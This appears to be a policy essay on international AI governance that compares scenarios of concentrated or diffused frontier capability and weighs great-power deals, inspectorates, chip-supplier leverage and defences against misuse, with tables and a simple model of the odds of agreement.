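If American and Chinese developers lead everyone else by three years and keep their models' weights secret, the main danger is military escalation, because each country's armed forces will adopt AI that the other can't examine. A deal between the two governments could also address most of the risk of losing control of AI, since only their companies could build the most capable systems.

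A deal among the leaders to slow down would not last indefinitely, because others would catch up. If the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of their previous speed while the others continue as before, a lead of *G* years disappears after *G*/(1 − *s*) years. At half speed, a three-year lead would last six years and a one-year lead would last two. The lead would last longer if the followers had been learning mainly by copying the leaders.

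Either power might also refuse the deal because it expects to win. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements on AI are possible only if a country that cheats can't keep a secret lead for long or gain a large advantage from it. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is more hopeful. It adds the shared risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation to a game-theory model of the race, and finds that they could give the players reason to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading.

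But slowing down might not make war less likely. In the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI. A slower race could prolong that period. Miles Brundage worries more about speed, because racing developers neglect safety and security. A slowdown with inspections would address both concerns better than one without, because inspectors would reduce each side's uncertainty about the other's progress.

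### One leader far ahead

If one state or company is well over a year ahead, domination becomes the main danger. The leader has little reason to accept limits, and its rivals have little to offer in return except a promise not to attack, though that would have some value. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, advises Washington to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first, and to run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China. Chinese planners could reasonably make similar preparations.

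Nuclear deterrence would limit what the country leading in AI could do. James Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike reliable, because thousands of steps would have to work together and nobody could test the whole attack in advance. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country that AGI had made enormously rich would still find it too dangerous to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

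This protects only nuclear-armed states and perhaps their allies, and only from conquest. The leader could still put economic pressure on Indonesia or Kenya. Other countries might have some time to respond, however. As CNAS points out, the leader would have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength or influence before it could become dominant, and that could fail.

A leading company presents a different problem, because its own government may be unable to control it. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, even though, according to Segal, American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran at the time. A country would probably have to give its own officials legal access to a leading company's most advanced systems before any foreign inspection could take place.

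Other countries would have reason to want a global inspectorate, but the leading country would have to let the inspectors in. It might do so if it expected its rivals to resort to sabotage otherwise. Karl Mueller suggests that rewards and reassurance can help prevent attacks, and work best when the benefits continue only as long as each side behaves well. The leader could, for example, give rivals continuing access to medical discoveries and allow limited inspections, as long as they left its data centres alone. The arrangement would fail if the leader stopped fearing its rivals, or if they thought it soon would.

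### A concentrated frontier with older capabilities public

In another possible world, a few companies hold the newest capabilities, but anyone can download a model that matches the best models from about a year earlier. Misuse by small groups is then the main danger, although loss of control and domination remain possible at the frontier.

Governments would need different arrangements for new capabilities and for older ones about to become widely available. The leading powers could set rules for new models, while most countries worked on defences against the older capabilities. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that such defences depend on how long governments have after learning of a dangerous capability before it spreads to malicious or irresponsible actors.

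Suppose software makers need ten months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and a comparable open model appears six months after the first one. Attackers then have four months to exploit the remaining flaws. If the first developer warns software makers two months before release, attackers have only two. Delaying the open model by two months would help just as much. But defences against a model that could help someone start a pandemic might take years to build, so governments would do better to keep its weights secret.

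*Superintelligence Strategy* also treats nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives governments time to make society more resilient. A pause at the frontier would keep new dangers from appearing, but it would not provide this time by itself, because open models could still catch up with the paused ones. The two powers would also have to restrict the release of weights.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) distinguishes commercial AI, which overlapping institutions already govern through standards and regulation, from strategic AI, which they do not govern. The distinction is useful, but a model can move from one category to the other. A company may sell a coding assistant that a government later uses to plan cyberattacks. If officials leave such a model to commercial standards bodies, they may discover its strategic importance only after its weights are public.

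### Many builders and few chip suppliers

Frontier development could also spread to twenty countries while nearly all of them still bought their chips from a few suppliers. Loss of control would probably be the main danger, because one careless developer could cause it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a coordinated pause becomes harder as more actors become capable of frontier development. Military escalation would also become harder to manage, because there would be many more pairs of rivals.

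This distribution suits a global inspectorate best, because the suppliers could refuse to sell chips to any country that kept inspectors out. Ansari cites a proposal by Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and covering the most advanced AI chips. The inspectors would have many sites to visit. According to research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), 30 countries host public cloud regions with the graphics chips used for AI. The United States and China together have 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world has 52.

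Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead. They think AI is too diffuse for one dominant power to control, and that an American-Chinese deal would leave out too many important actors. They also doubt that an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could work. Military and civilian AI can be almost identical, so inspectors might have to examine both military and commercial secrets.

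Members of the cartel would make their military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or a digital watermark, and would supply advanced military AI only to countries that did the same. This could reduce escalation, because rivals would be less likely to mistake a civilian drone for a weapon. But it would do little to prevent an accident with a civilian model, and an army planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to omit the watermark.

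Either arrangement could fail if one major supplier sold chips without conditions. The suppliers might also use their position to extract political favours, which would make them the new source of domination. An inspectorate could reduce that risk by publishing the conditions for buying chips and certifying any country that met them.

### Frontier models on cheap hardware

Finally, open models as capable as any in the world might run on hardware that a small business could afford. Running costs have already fallen quickly for older capabilities. Stanford researchers cited by Gomes found that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

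Misuse would be the main danger, and careless users could also lose control of powerful systems. Pavel and colleagues describe a similar world in "The Wild Frontier", where criminals, companies and governments all use AGI for their own ends and states lose power. The US and China could not recall the models, and neither could an inspectorate. Governments could still cooperate on defence, but poorer countries might not be able to afford it.

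Some would still dominate others even if everyone had the same model, because a company with a million chips could run far more copies of it than a village clinic with one.

The table names the most useful arrangement for each danger and marks the main danger in each case.

| Distribution | Military escalation | Misuse by small groups | Loss of control | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers far ahead | Two-power deal (main danger) | Security for model weights | Two-power limits on training | Global body that can warn outsiders |
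| One leader far ahead | Nuclear deterrence | Leader's own controls | National law, plus foreign inspectors if admitted | National law, deterrence and outside inspection (main danger) |
| Older capabilities public | Two-power deal | Wide defence and limits on releasing weights (main danger) | Two-power rules for the frontier | Global inspectorate and pressure from middle powers |
| Many builders, few chip suppliers | Deals between pairs of rivals | Security standards as a condition of buying chips | Inspectorate backed by suppliers (main danger) | Published conditions for buying chips |
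| Frontier models on cheap hardware | Hotlines and attribution | Defence and resilience (main danger) | Emergency response in nearly every country | Wider access to compute |

### Where late 2026 fits

Late 2026 most resembles the world in which frontier capabilities are concentrated and older ones are public, except that the public models are less than a year behind. Raschka puts the best open model three months behind the frontier on general tests, and Lee and Barry put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. Attackers already use open models.

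No company's public models are far ahead of its rivals'. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's closest model not far behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Few countries other than the United States and China have developers near the frontier. The largest open models need about ten advanced chips, which are not cheap.

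AI capability could become more widely spread or more concentrated. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in about eleven months. This forecast is weak because Epoch AI's longer record shows no clear trend in the lag. The leaders may also pull away if AI speeds up their research, as Segal thinks possible.

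Public rankings could miss a shift to a single leader. A company might build a much stronger model and use it privately for months, which would create a single leader before other governments knew. CNAS similarly says that AGI may arrive gradually or without outsiders observing it.

### When global rules are both needed and possible

Diffusion of AI capability makes global rules more necessary but also harder to agree on. This complicates the hypothesis that concentration favours great-power deals and diffusion favours global institutions. A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine.

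Suppose that *n* actors are equally dangerous, that an agreement removes all of its members' risk, and that two leaders already have a deal. The deal leaves out (*n* − 2)/*n* of the danger. If a universal agreement requires everyone's consent, and each actor independently consents with probability *a*, the expected share of the danger that an attempt at universal agreement would remove is

((*n* − 2)/*n*) × *a*^*n*.

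| Actors | Danger outside the two-member deal | Expected gain if *a* = 90% | Expected gain if *a* = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 24% | 31% |
| 6 | 67% | 35% | 59% |
| 11 | 82% | 26% | 66% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% | 60% |
| 50 | 96% | 0.5% | 35% |

If each actor has a 90% chance of consenting, attempting a universal agreement is most valuable with five or six actors. Beyond that, the chance of agreement falls faster than the need for it grows. Real treaties rarely need unanimous consent to take effect, so the chance probably falls less steeply than this.

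How reluctant each actor is to consent can matter more than how many actors there are. With twenty actors, raising each one's chance of consent from 90% to 98% increases the expected gain from 11% to 60%. Chip suppliers could have that effect if only countries that joined could buy from them. The hypothesis therefore seems most accurate when capability has spread to a moderate number of states but something they all need remains scarce. Once people can run frontier models on ordinary hardware, governments lose much of that leverage.

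### Those whom concentration leaves out

Concentration of AI capability in one or two countries creates a need for global institutions, because most other countries would have to live with those countries' decisions. Many have had little part in AI governance so far. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

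Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that restricting open-weight models would deepen this dependence. Few countries in the Global South can train their own advanced models, but many can download and adapt open ones. If governments block open models without providing an alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels or unregulated foreign providers, which would make their use of AI harder for officials to monitor. He proposes safeguards built into chips and an international body that would do for AI roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

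His argument shows why excluded countries would want such a body, but it doesn't give the leading powers a reason to create one. Chesterman makes the same criticism of much writing on AI governance, which explains why "we" need institutions but not why those with power would build them. He adds that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, and their interests may differ from any government's.

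The excluded countries have something to trade, because the leading powers may need them to inspect data centres on their own territory, stop chip smuggling and discourage dangerous releases. In return, these countries could demand access to inspectors' reports and subsidised use of advanced models in monitored data centres. But a country with neither data centres nor ports that smugglers use would have much less to offer, even though it might need protection just as much.

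Concentrated capability can therefore favour a great-power deal and still make a global body necessary. The hypothesis is more useful for identifying who has the power to make rules than for identifying who needs them.

### What to do when prohibition fails

If anyone can run a frontier model cheaply, a ban on dangerous models will probably fail, whether it comes from a great-power agreement or a global institution. Fearon expects the spread of weapons of mass destruction to small groups to be a bigger threat than an AI-enabled victory in a great-power war. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing that spread, but that AI's civilian benefits will make preventing it extremely difficult.

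Governments could still restrict the other things an attacker needs. Someone who uses AI to design a virus may have to order synthetic DNA, and the company that makes it can check whether the sequence is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such screening as a way to build resilience, along with planning responses to cyberattacks and teaching people to recognise false media. It cautions that such efforts are uneven and largely untested.

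DNA screening needs broad international participation, because an attacker can buy from whichever company doesn't check. This is true even though a global ban on the AI model would be hopeless. A global institution can therefore still do useful work after AI has spread widely, provided that its members stop trying to control every copy of the software.

Attribution, or finding out who carried out an attack, would also become more important, because deterrence depends on it. Chesterman recommends rules that would let investigators trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. Mueller considers better attribution unequivocally desirable for deterrence between great powers, since it helps a state respond to an attack without making its rivals feel less secure.

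Much of the remaining work is national. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They recommend making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, without relying on winning the race or restricting it. A country can start this without a treaty. But stronger defences at home won't help a neighbour whose hospitals run old software, so richer countries would still have reason to share fixes and expertise.

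### Whether a two-power deal should come first

An early deal between Washington and Beijing could make a later global agreement easier. The two governments would learn which inspections work, and other countries could adopt the same methods. Vaynman and Volpe argue that early rules can also make cheating harder later. Iran had more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections under the NPT. Developers might similarly find it expensive to remove monitoring equipment once they had designed their data centres around it.

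A deal that limited both training and the release of model weights could also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while other countries prepared their defences and trained inspectors.

The same deal could become an obstacle if its founders wrote themselves permanent privileges. Once the United States and China felt safe from each other, they might see little reason to admit others or accept the rules they applied to everyone else. The NPT still recognises only five nuclear powers, more than half a century after it came into force. The council that Scher and colleagues propose could admit other powerful states, but its founders could refuse to admit any, citing the need for quick decisions.

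The founders could reduce this risk by publishing the conditions for joining and setting an end date for the deal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an agreement restricting AI last for a fixed period. At the start, its members would set up a new organisation to decide the conditions for safely relaxing the limits once that period ends. It could also prepare the agreement for more members.

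Finke would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that figure because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. An outsider that suddenly acquired enough chips could catch up with the members in roughly the same time, so a longer notice period might leave members bound by the agreement while the outsider overtook them. This risk also gives the founders a reason to recruit any country that could build such a data centre.

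Many countries can agree on modest commitments before the United States and China reach a deal. Chesterman notes that human rights law developed partly because governments began with commitments that required little but that many could accept. Nearly every country could agree now on how to report AI accidents, while Washington and Beijing negotiated stricter limits for their own companies.

A crisis could change the order. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions usually follow disasters, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. But an AI accident would not produce trained inspectors or tested equipment, and without them both great powers could sign a new treaty and then cheat, as in "The Corked Bottle".
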